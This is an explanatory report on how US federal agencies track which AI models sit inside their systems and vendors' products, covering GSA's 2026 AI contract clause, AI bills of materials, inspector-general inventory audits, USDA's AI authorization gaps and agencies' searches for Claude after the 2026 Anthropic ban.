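VentureBeat reports a January 2026 survey of 200 US chief information security officers by Panorays, which sells software for managing supplier risk. In the survey, 15% said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, up from 3% a year earlier. These are self-assessments and cover all software, so they don't give a value for *p*, but they suggest that few organisations could trace every chain. Merritt Baer, the chief security officer of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that companies have approved "an interface, not the underlying system".

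### Exchange agreements and subprocessor lists

Agencies already have to keep fairly detailed records of their own links to other systems. NIST's control CA-3, "Information Exchange", requires an organisation to approve each exchange of data with another system and manage it through an agreement, like the one between the payroll office and its bank. The agreement must also state the impact level of the information. NIST includes CA-3 in its baselines (standard sets of controls) for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

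NIST has also written an addition to CA-3 for "transitive information exchanges", but it is optional because NIST left it out of all three baselines. An organisation that adopts it must identify the downstream exchanges made through the systems it connects to, and take steps to stop an exchange when it cannot verify the downstream system's controls. The VA could have used this to record that Andesite passes data to Bedrock. The addition would still not require anyone to name Claude, because it covers exchanges between systems and Claude runs inside Amazon's system.

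Many vendors publish a list of *subprocessors*, the other companies that handle customers' data for them. An important reason is European data-protection law, which requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before using another processor. If the authorisation is general, the company must announce changes so that the customer can object. US agencies can obtain similar lists through their contracts.

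A typical entry in a subprocessor list gives the subprocessor's name, location and purpose. For Andesite, it might read "Amazon Web Services, cloud hosting, United States", which could also describe a product with no AI in it. Anthropic might not appear, since it doesn't handle the data when Amazon runs Claude. Baer advises customers to also ask vendors which models they rely on, where those models run and what the product switches to if one fails. Otherwise, a product could switch to another company's model during an outage without the customer knowing.

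### Contract terms

OMB's main memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 (2025), leaves much of this to each agency. It tells agencies to consider whether a solicitation should make vendors disclose any AI they use in performing the contract, and to require notice before vendors add new AI features. It doesn't prescribe a common list of models. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, although these are likely places for a model to be added without the agency noticing.

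The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a more demanding clause. Its March draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). A June draft covered only large language models (LLMs), the models that write text and code, and only where they processed government data.

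The June draft would have come close to giving agencies the missing lines. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to disclose every LLM they used or made available within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. They would also have had to name the companies that developed, operated, integrated and provided the models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that these duties would have applied to the whole supply chain, including companies not party to the main contract. But Venable notes that the draft exempted AI embedded in common commercial products and LLM features "incidental" to the purchase, and did not define "incidental".

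GSA announced the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, and it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the LLM must be a material feature of what the government is buying. The clause takes precedence over a contractor's standard terms of service where the two conflict.

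GSA also removed the June draft's definitions of the four roles that companies would have had to disclose. The final clause instead defines a subcontractor partly by whether it handles government data. If the VA bought Andesite's product under a contract with this clause, the duties would probably pass to Amazon, which processes the VA's data, but not to Anthropic, which doesn't. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should follow the data, "not the model's authorship".

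The change may matter little for finding a model, because Amazon and Andesite both know which model they use and can tell the agency. It matters more if an official needs to know how a model was made. For example, the developer may be the only one who knows whether it trained a new model from an older one with a known flaw.

The final clause offers another way to learn a model's name. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), contractors that supply agentic systems must provide a summary of recorded "model routing decisions", meaning which model a product chose for a task. The agency must be able to retrieve the summary through a documented API, so it could in principle copy the names into its inventory automatically. But the duty applies only to the extent that the system makes and records such decisions. A contractor that lacks a required capability when it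 wins the contract may develop one on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute.

The clause also requires a contractor to notify the agency within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safeguards, makes answers less accurate or increases bias. The June draft had called for at least 30 days' notice before a planned material change. Zava points out that the seven-day deadline gives no advance warning, because it starts when the contractor identifies the change. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if it is a major version or 15 if it is a minor one.

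When another company decides to retire the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency whose vendor received that notice directly could have had nearly eight weeks to prepare. Each additional company between Anthropic and the agency could shorten that time.

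### AI bills of materials

Contracts can require vendors to disclose their models, but agencies could process the disclosures more easily if every vendor used the same format. An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software inside a product. It extends the software bill of materials, which security staff use to check whether a program contains a faulty library. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX gained support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX gained profiles for AI and datasets in 2024.

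A CycloneDX file can record:

- a model's name, version and supplier
- its *hash*, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
- its pedigree, meaning the earlier models from which someone made it
- its task, architecture and training datasets
- its measured performance, intended uses and known limitations
- outside services that the product calls, with their providers and network addresses

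SPDX records much of the same information and adds fields such as the energy a model consumes and whether its training involved sensitive personal information.

The pedigree field can link a fine-tuned model to its original when the product name does not. If the bill of materials for the payroll office's "payroll-helper" named the model the office had fine-tuned to make it, a search for that model would also find payroll-helper. The hash would help identify weights on an agency's own servers, but it is less useful to a company such as Andesite, which never holds Claude's weights and so cannot calculate their hash. Andesite could instead list Bedrock as an outside service and give the model identifier that its software requests.

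A bill of materials describes a version of a product, but an official wants to know about a particular deployment. If a product can use any of four models, its bill may list all four, and the agency would need routing records to learn which one handled its data. A vendor can also omit most of the useful details, because CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component. A file that lists a machine-learning model called "assistant" and gives no other details about it is valid.

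Developers describe their models in voluntary documents called model cards. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The study covers shared models rather than commercial products, and an official can locate a model without knowing its environmental impact. But it suggests that offering developers a standard form isn't enough to get them to complete it.

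Governments have encouraged AI bills of materials more than they have required them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supported a community group that described how organisations could use them, and the G7's cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for them in 2025. In January 2026, OMB withdrew its government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure development practices. It left each agency to decide what assurances to seek, including whether to ask for a software bill of materials, so a vendor may have to give a full list to one agency and none to another.

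### Vendors' objections

Some vendors regard which models they use and how they combine them as trade secrets. GSA accepted part of this argument in June, when its draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The argument is reasonable for prompts, training data and the rules a product uses to choose between models, but weaker for a model's name and version, which reveal much less about how the product works. The VA named Andesite's model in a public document, and an agency that wanted more confidentiality could keep the names in a record available only to its contracting and security staff. Federal law already restricts officials from disclosing companies' trade secrets.

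Frequent model changes are a more practical difficulty. A vendor might switch models to save money or let software choose one for each request, so a list could be out of date within days. The app developers' association ACT (2026) asked GSA to replace its "absolute" wording on material changes with a risk-based standard. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that LLM providers would probably be unable to comply with the clause unless they ran custom systems for the government.

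A vendor can automatically record the model names in its API requests and give agencies the log, which avoids the burden of writing a notice by hand for every change. The log would be inexact if a name referred only to the current version, unless the model's provider returned a more precise name with each answer. Such logging would also require vendors to do more than GSA's final clause does, since the clause covers routing decisions only if the system records them.

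Developers of open-weight models have a stronger case for exemption, since they may publish a file and never learn who runs it. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June draft's duties for these developers unworkable, and ACT wanted GSA to exclude developers that host no services. An agency can usually get what it needs from the company that runs the weights, because that company knows which file it downloaded. But if the file is a fine-tuned copy with no record of the original model, the company may be unable to name that model, even if its contract requires it to.

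## How accurate are the inventories agencies already keep?

When a vendor tells an agency which model its product uses, that information is useful only if someone records it and keeps the record up to date. Agencies have had more than twenty years to practise this with ordinary information systems. How well they have done gives a rough idea of how well they might track AI models, which change more often and are harder to recognise.

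### How inspectors general grade an inventory

FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year. At most agencies, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal audit office independent of the agency's managers, does the evaluation or hires an accounting firm to do it. The evaluators all answer the same 25 questions in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025).

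One of them, Metric 7, asks to what extent the agency maintains a "comprehensive and accurate inventory of its information systems" and of the connections between them. Cloud systems, public websites and third-party systems all count. The evaluator chooses one of five levels:

| Level | What it means for the system inventory |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has not defined how it compiles and maintains the inventory |
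| 2. Defined | The agency has defined policies and procedures for the inventory |
| 3. Consistently implemented | The agency follows those procedures consistently |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency also makes sure that the systems on the list undergo continuous security monitoring |
| 5. Optimized | The agency uses automation to keep a central inventory, including hardware and software components, up to date in near-real time |

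OMB regards Level 4 as effective, although an inspector general may call a whole security programme effective at a lower level.

The levels describe how an agency manages its inventory, and none of them requires anyone to estimate how many systems are missing. An evaluator can award Level 2 without finding any omissions. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 involves monitoring systems already on the list, which does little to reveal systems that aren't. Only Level 5 mentions software components, and a model would be listed as one if the agency treated it as part of a larger system. An agency can therefore earn an "effective" grade with an inventory that has nowhere to list models.

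OMB and the inspectors general's council had planned to re-evaluate the questions for fiscal year 2026. On 17 March 2026 they instead told evaluators to reuse the 2025 set, according to FHFA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026). This makes grades from the two years easier to compare, but Metric 7 still does not mention AI.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

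The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a good overall grade but a weak inventory. Its regional and programme offices review their own lists of systems every year, and each sends a signed memorandum to the central security office. The chief information security officer must validate the numbers before they go to OMB. EPA OIG (2025) found that the written procedure for the yearly inventory left out this validation, and the security office could produce no evidence that anyone had done it. The auditors said the EPA had no assurance that its list was complete, but they did not name any missing systems.

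The EPA had not fixed this when the auditors returned, so EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) left the system inventory at Level 2 for fiscal 2025. The same audit rated the overall security programme at Level 4 and called it effective.

The earlier EPA audit also compared the agency's records of software purchases with the software on its network. It found 1,543 installations with no matching purchase, and 128 purchases, worth about $5.9 million, with no matching installation. The EPA's tool finds installed programs automatically but does not match them to purchases. These mismatches matter if an agency plans to track models as software components, because an employee who downloads an open-weight model for free leaves no purchase record.

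The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined a single inventory in much more detail in *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026). In November 2025 the department's central register held 980 unclassified systems, subsystems and applications in operation. The auditors checked the records of 21 operational systems in three parts of the department, and only one record met all the department's requirements. They considered many of the faults insignificant, but 11 records lacked approved privacy documents. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole register.

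For someone looking for a model, a system with no record is a bigger problem than one whose record is missing documents, because an official can still see from an incomplete record that the system exists. The Justice Department discovered several unrecorded systems in 2023. That February, attackers used ransomware, software that locks up data, against a Marshals Service system that held 15 terabytes of sensitive law-enforcement and personal information. The service's leaders had allowed the system to bypass the agency's IT rules for over a decade. The Deputy Attorney General then told the head of every component to certify that its inventory was accurate. Ten of the department's more than 40 components had systems they had never recorded. As in the Public Citizen lawsuit, the department's list grew after it asked every component.

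An official told the auditors that the 2023 exercise was a one-time event. The department's regular quarterly checks cover only the systems it classes as "FISMA-reportable", which make up 36% of the register. The rest have no regular department-wide check, even though OMB applies FISMA's security requirements to every system. A system normally counts as reportable if it supports an essential mission, is critical infrastructure or a high-value asset, or processes personal information, but officials can make exceptions without recording their reasons. The auditors' sample included two systems that should have been classed as reportable but were not. An AI tool that summarises published court opinions might meet none of the criteria, so a component could register it once and never have to confirm the entry.

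The Marshals Service has since shown how an agency can check more often. Each system's owner and security officer meet every month to go through a checklist of 17 tasks, including updating the system's record. The inspector general recommended that the department consider this process when it plans checks for all its systems. An agency could easily include a question on such a checklist about whether anyone had added or replaced an AI model.

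Less detail is available about other agencies. The accounting firm KPMG found that the Energy Department had not fully implemented a comprehensive inventory of its systems, according to ExecutiveGov. At the Small Business Administration (SBA), auditors found that the lists of hardware and software were not always up to date. Officials blamed a move to a new management system, according to FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA's information security program*. The inspector general of the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, announced a *Management Advisory* (2026) in July, but the public notice gives no findings.

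The Federal Housing Finance Agency's audit results were almost the reverse of the EPA's. Auditors rated its security programme at Level 2 and called it ineffective, but they made no finding against its system inventory. Their new findings were about overdue security assessments and unused accounts that staff had not disabled.

| Agency | Overall security grade | Did auditors fault the system inventory? |
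|---|---|---|
| EPA (fiscal 2025) | Level 4, effective | Yes: nobody could show that the data had a central check |
| Justice (2026) | None, because the audit covered only the inventory | Yes: incomplete records and no regular check of most systems |
| Energy | Not reported | Yes: no fully comprehensive inventory |
| SBA (fiscal 2025) | Largely ineffective | Not directly: the reported faults were in hardware and software lists |
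| Federal Housing Finance Agency (fiscal 2026) | Level 2, not effective | No |
| Defense (fiscal 2025) | Not public | Unknown |

Auditors faulted the system inventory at three of the six agencies. The audits differed in scope and the agencies were not a random sample, so these results don't give an error rate.

The clean result at the Federal Housing Finance Agency is also limited, because its auditors picked the systems they tested from the agency's own inventory. Justice's auditors likewise picked theirs from the central register. Auditors using this method can find errors in the entries but not systems missing from the inventory. The best recent evidence about missing systems comes from Justice's 2023 certification exercise, which was not an audit.

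At both the EPA and the Justice Department, a central office relied on local offices to report their own systems and did too little to check their reports. Agencies compile their lists of AI uses in much the same way.

### The AI use-case inventory

President Trump created the AI use-case inventory with Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. Two years later, Congress required it by law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill. OMB's current rules, in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, require agencies to publish an inventory every year.

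A use case is a specific situation in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. "Summarising patients' records" could be one, whichever model or computer is used. Agencies describe each use, name the supplier of any commercial software and report whether the use is "high-impact". OMB applies this label when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, such as whether a person gets housing, credit or a job. Some agencies, including the VA and NASA, also name the model in some entries.

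Agencies don't have to report every use of AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out uses that concern national security, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The executive order also excluded AI embedded in common commercial products and most research. The government-wide list therefore omits some of the most sensitive uses of AI and possibly some of the most ordinary ones.

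Agencies reported 1,757 uses of AI for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, when 56 agencies took part. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most for 2025, with 447, up from 271. Some of this growth surely reflects new uses, but some may come from agencies reporting uses they had missed before, and the totals don't show how much comes from each.

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses, about 12%, as high-impact. The VA accounted for 215 of them, more than half of all the uses it reported. That high share is plausible because the VA runs a large hospital system. But each agency decides for itself which uses count as high-impact, so a cautious agency will report more of them than a less cautious one with the same software.

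The number of reported uses is also a poor guide to the number of deployments. Agencies reported 102 uses of a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. A department with one Copilot subscription could report ten uses, one for each office that found a different purpose. An agency might also report an agent that works across three systems as a single use. An official can trace a use to the place where its model runs only if the entry identifies the systems involved.

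### What GAO found in the early lists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of the agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, some of which omitted the stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

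GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory to GAO in March 2024 as evidence that it had done so, but GAO found that gaps remained.

These results are several years old, and OMB has since rewritten the rules, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the 2025 list is. The results also mainly concern the quality of the entries. GAO checked what agencies had reported against the reporting instructions, which works well for finding empty fields but poorly for finding uses that nobody reported.

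Newer evidence suggests that the weaknesses of the two kinds of inventory are related. MeriTalk reports that the EPA's inspector general has told the agency to keep building its AI use-case inventory, and that its advice on AI repeated the point about validating data from regional and programme offices. An office that leaves a system off one inventory may well leave its AI off the other.

### The Agriculture Department's two lists

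In May 2026, the Agriculture Department's inspector general published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, which compared the department's AI use-case inventory with its authorization records. The 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. Inspectors checked whether each use had an authorization to operate and whether it appeared in the Cyber Security Assessment and Management tool (CSAM), the database where the department keeps those records.

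The inspectors worked remotely from July 2025 to March 2026. They interviewed the chief information officer's staff, examined the AI inventory, and compared the department's practices with federal and departmental rules. They used the 2024 inventory because the department did not publish its 2025 inventory until January 2026, which left the newest public list at least a year out of date for most of the inspection.

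The two sets of records barely overlapped:

| Status of the AI use | Number | Share of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization before operation, and no record in CSAM | 73 | 89% |
| Authorization, but required documents missing from CSAM | 2 | 2% |
| Authorization and the required documents | 7 | 9% |

The department already had to document and inventory its systems before the new AI rules, so those rules do not explain this. Its 2014 regulation requires an authorization to operate for all its IT systems, including cloud services and systems that contractors provide, and requires staff to keep the supporting documents in CSAM. Its 2019 regulation requires a complete and accurate inventory of every system or service and its components, which is more than section 3505(c) requires.

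The inspector general said the gap arose because the department had put AI adoption ahead of security and governance. M-25-21 gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to update their IT, data, security and privacy policies to cover AI. When the inspectors asked for the new policies, officials said they had not updated or written any. The department had met four of the seven M-25-21 requirements that the inspectors reviewed. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, and published an AI strategy and its yearly inventory. It had not updated its policies, written one on generative AI or put in place the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. An agency can therefore meet the requirement to publish an AI inventory even when most of the uses listed in it have no security authorization.

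Another weakness was that the department compiled the AI inventory solely by asking the people responsible for AI uses to report them once a year. The inspector general concluded that nobody could verify that the inventory was complete and accurate, and warned that self-reporting could create "a false sense of security". The figure of 73 therefore covers only reported uses. Employees who used AI without approval had little reason to report it, so the number of uses missing from CSAM could be higher.

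The inspectors also asked for evidence that the department had assessed eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact. They found that the chief information officer's staff had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Because the eight cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they are a reason for caution about the government-wide count of high-impact uses, which depends on such reviews.

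### Can a use be inside an authorized system?

The Agriculture Department may not have been running 73 unauthorized AI systems, because that figure counts AI uses, and FISMA requires officials to authorize systems.

A forestry office might count trees in aerial photographs with a model on a cloud platform that its department has authorized. The authorization can cover this work if the official who signed it considered the model and the data. A search of CSAM for "tree counting" would find nothing, even though the platform is listed under its own name. Another office might do the same work with a website that no official has assessed, and the search would again find nothing. The first office's problem is a missing cross-reference, but the second has sent government data to a service whose risks nobody has accepted.

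The inspection report does not explain how the inspectors matched uses to systems, so we can't tell from it how many of the 73 resemble the first office and how many the second. Some details suggest that at least a few were inside authorized systems. The report uses "AI systems" and "approved AI use cases" interchangeably, which makes it easier to overlook a use that shares a system with other work. The department was also still exploring a way to identify systems that use AI and flag them in CSAM. Without such a flag, an inspector could read the entry for an authorized platform without learning that it contained a model.

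Other details suggest the opposite. One exhibit in the report is titled "System ATO Status for Active AI Use Cases" (ATO stands for authorization to operate), which suggests that the inspectors were looking for the system behind each use. They found an authorization for nine uses, so they could match uses to systems at least some of the time. Most importantly, the department agreed with the finding, even though it had good reason to point out that its AI was running inside authorized systems if that was true.

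Some of the 73 uses were probably inside authorized systems, but it's unlikely that all of them were. Even for those that were, the authorization might be out of date. For example, an official might have approved a platform in 2022 and never reviewed the language model that the vendor added in 2024.

The difference between the two explanations matters a great deal for assessing security, but much less for finding a model. In either case, an official who started from the AI inventory could not have traced 73 of the 82 uses to a record in CSAM, and so could not have learned there which servers or vendor accounts to inspect. Starting from CSAM would have been no easier, because the department had no established way to mark the systems that used AI.

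### The department's answer

The chief information officer's staff accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations and gave a date for each. By 30 June 2026 they would introduce an AI checklist for every IT purchase, to confirm that any AI use was in the AI inventory and had been assessed for impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or reject the purchase. By 30 September they would require an impact assessment for every AI use, based on a government-wide template. By 31 December they would review the department's policies and introduce a new process linking AI to authorizations.

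The new process is the most relevant to the system inventory. When AI is added to an authorized system, or to a new system that needs authorization, the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer would review the authorization and analyse the effects of the change. If no risk assessment already existed, for example from FedRAMP, the department would do its own.

The purchasing checklist should catch a chatbot that an office buys. It would not catch an employee who downloads open weights for free or uses a personal account, since neither involves a purchase. It could also miss a model that a vendor adds to software the department already owns. The authorization review is meant to cover that case, but it can start only when somebody notices the addition. For cloud services, the change notices that FedRAMP requires could trigger the review if the department sends them to the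 right people.

The inspectors started with the AI inventory and looked for each use in CSAM. If the department flagged AI systems in CSAM, staff could also do the reverse and look for each flagged system in the AI inventory. They could then use the overlap to roughly estimate how many AI systems are missing from both, as ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI inventory leads to 80 systems, CSAM flags 50, and 40 appear in both. The AI inventory therefore covers 40 of the 50 flagged systems, or 80%. If it covers the same share of all the department's AI systems, the department has about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different systems, so about ten are on neither.

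The estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make a system more likely to appear on the other. In practice, well-organised offices probably report to both lists and careless ones to neither, in which case more than ten systems would be missing. To count any overlap, the department would also have to match each use in the AI inventory to its underlying system by recording that system's CSAM identifier beside the entry.

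## What happened when agencies had to find every use of one company's models?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To comply, agencies had to find out where they were using Claude, including inside other companies' software. The order was an unplanned test of whether their inventories could show this.

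### The dispute and the order

According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and argued that the uses that worried Anthropic were already prohibited. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label, and Anthropic sued. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one statute, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under another, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

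The second case is not over. In mid-October, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's request. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still expected the full court to take the case.

Hegseth's order went further than the president's. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, while the Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon later narrowed the contractor ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defence contracts. Even the narrower ban required thousands of companies to know which models their software used.

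### What the civilian agencies had listed

In the AI use-case inventory for 2025, agencies named Claude 25 times. Government Executive found that most of these uses were at the Department of State and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In early March, FedScoop reviewed the disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. FedScoop called this "almost certainly an undercount", since many entries don't specify a model.

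FedScoop then asked agencies what they were doing about the order. Their answers can be set beside what they had disclosed for 2025:

| Agency | What it had disclosed | What emerged after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Nothing about Claude | About 100 engineers had been coding with Anthropic's products |
| Office of Personnel Management | Claude for summarising, drafting and decision support, still in a test environment | The agency stopped shortly after the announcement |
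| International Trade Administration | A plan to automate reports, charts and documentation with Claude | The agency "no longer uses Claude" |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot, both using Claude | NASA was evaluating its AI and would meet the six-month deadline |
| Veterans Affairs | Claude inside the security company Andesite's product | The department did not reply |

The Treasury is the clearest case of a missing entry, though the reason is uncertain. A spokesman told FedScoop that the department's most common use of Anthropic's products was Claude Code, a programming tool. Perhaps nobody reported it, or somebody reported AI-assisted coding without naming the product. Engineers might also have started using it after the Treasury compiled its 2025 list, which would make the list outdated but not wrong. In any of these cases, an official who searched the inventory for "Claude"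 would have had no reason to call the Treasury.

The Treasury nevertheless knew within days roughly how many engineers the order affected. Someone there must have had better information than the inventory contained, quite possibly from a list of software licences or from the programming teams' managers. The department also said the engineers had moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools.

NASA's list may also have had a gap. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* names the Jet Propulsion Laboratory among the organisations that had tried or adopted Claude. NASA's two listed chatbots were for other centres, Goddard and Langley. The omission may not have been a mistake, since agencies can leave most research uses off the list, but someone looking for Claude there would still have missed the laboratory.

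### Accounts and dependencies

Agencies could act quickly when they controlled the account through which employees used Claude. HHS immediately shut off enterprise access across the department. The Office of Personnel Management also stopped quickly, though it had barely begun to use the tool. An administrator can disable an account without knowing what each employee does with it, so these quick stops are weak evidence of how good an agency's inventory was.

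The General Services Administration did something similar for the whole government, in two steps that didn't require a list of users. According to Taft, it removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, its site for trying out AI models, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts through which many agencies buy.

Finding the software that relied on Claude was harder. On the Monday after the order, HHS's AI office told staff it was still waiting for guidance on "applications and systems that leverage Claude or other Anthropic technologies". It asked the chief information officers of the department's divisions to start contingency planning so that a forced change would not cause disruption. According to FedScoop, the office wanted them to focus on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives" and not change anything yet.

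HHS had to ask its divisions which applications would stop working without Claude, even though its disclosures were probably better than most. It had reported more AI uses than any other agency and was one of the two that named Claude most often. A use-case entry can record that an office summarises documents with Claude, but it doesn't record which other programs depend on the same connection. The interface entries in a system inventory are closer to what HHS needed, as long as they name the model as well as the vendor.

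A count of uses shows little about their scale. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, serves thousands of employees and draws on technology from the data-analysis company Palantir. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that officials would remove Claude from it, and that the order supported the department's decision to build the tool on several models. If an agency lists a chatbot for thousands of people as one use, it counts the same in the total of 25 as the Office of Personnel Management's small trial.

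### The Pentagon's search

The Pentagon doesn't have to report its AI uses, so outsiders had no list to compare with what it found. Its search is easier to follow through the orders it issued. Most of the dates here come from memos that Breaking Defense obtained for *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | Six months, or about 27 August |
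| 6 March | Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies sends a memo to senior leaders | 180 days, or 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a second, almost identical memo | 180 days, or 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | Not reported |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, after a report due on 1 August |

In the March memo, Davies told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. CBS News reports that this included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one for mission-critical activities if no alternative existed and the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk.

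Davies dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk" from the April memo. A few days earlier, a federal judge had temporarily barred the government from enforcing the designation, according to Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*. The ruling may explain the change, but Breaking Defense does not give a reason.

The instruction then moved slowly. The Air Force took 49 days to issue an order less than a page long, and the laboratory's letter came 49 days after that, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory had contacted some of its contractors earlier, but a company that first learned of the requirement from the July letter had 23 days to find and report every use of Anthropic's products.

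Davies's office could have written directly to the owners of systems that contained Claude in March if it had had a reliable list of those systems. Breaking Defense describes letters and a reporting form but does not mention a system inventory. This is weak evidence that the inventory played no part, because security staff could have consulted it without anyone mentioning that in a memo. But the laboratory would have had less reason to ask its contractors about their models if it already had a complete record of them.

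### What contractors had to report

The laboratory asked contractors to look for Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems and to report through a web form hosted by Microsoft. Breaking Defense notes that the search could be difficult because an application may rely on Anthropic through another company's product.

Some contractors may also have had a legal duty to investigate under the second of the two statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March that an order based on that law requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied a banned product to the government or used one while carrying out a contract. The contractor must report any such product within three business days and describe its corrective action within ten. The spring injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, so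 another law firm, A&O Shearman, advised contractors that some of their duties continued.

By July, contractors were receiving inconsistent requests. In a note that month, Mayer Brown (2026) described prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, writing their own certificates for subcontractors to sign. Some certificates let a subcontractor either certify that it had found no Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of its systems and its own suppliers, or report that it had found some and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date.

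A signed certificate is stronger evidence than an ordinary survey answer. Mayer Brown warned that a careless or incomplete response could expose a company to liability under the federal law against false statements. The people who reported AI uses to the Agriculture Department each year faced no legal risk that serious. But a subcontractor's certificate is only as reliable as the answers the subcontractor gets from its suppliers. Certificates with different wording are also hard to combine, because one company may be reporting the result of an audit and another only what its managers know.

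Contractors were also unsure what counted as use. Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, had built its products on Claude. Its head of product, Harold Schultz Neto, told Washington Technology that the company had switched its products to Google's Gemini but still used Claude to write code. Another industry source said some companies used Anthropic's tools only to test a product's security or review its code.

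A list of running models would omit this kind of use, because Claude has finished its work before the government receives the product. Whether the omission matters depends on which danger officials are worried about. Hegseth argued in court that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. That could not happen to a finished program that no longer calls the model. Davies warned in her memo that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, and a model could introduce one while writing the code. To guard against that, officials would need records of how suppliers made their software as well as what it runs.

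Microsoft's response also made product names an unreliable way to identify where Claude was available. According to The Jerusalem Post, Microsoft said it would keep offering Claude through Microsoft 365, GitHub and its AI Foundry service to customers other than the Pentagon. Two organisations could therefore list the same Microsoft product when only one of them had access to Claude. An inventory would have to record each customer's deployment to distinguish them. A defence contractor with an ordinary commercial subscription would need to check its settings before filling in the laboratory's form.

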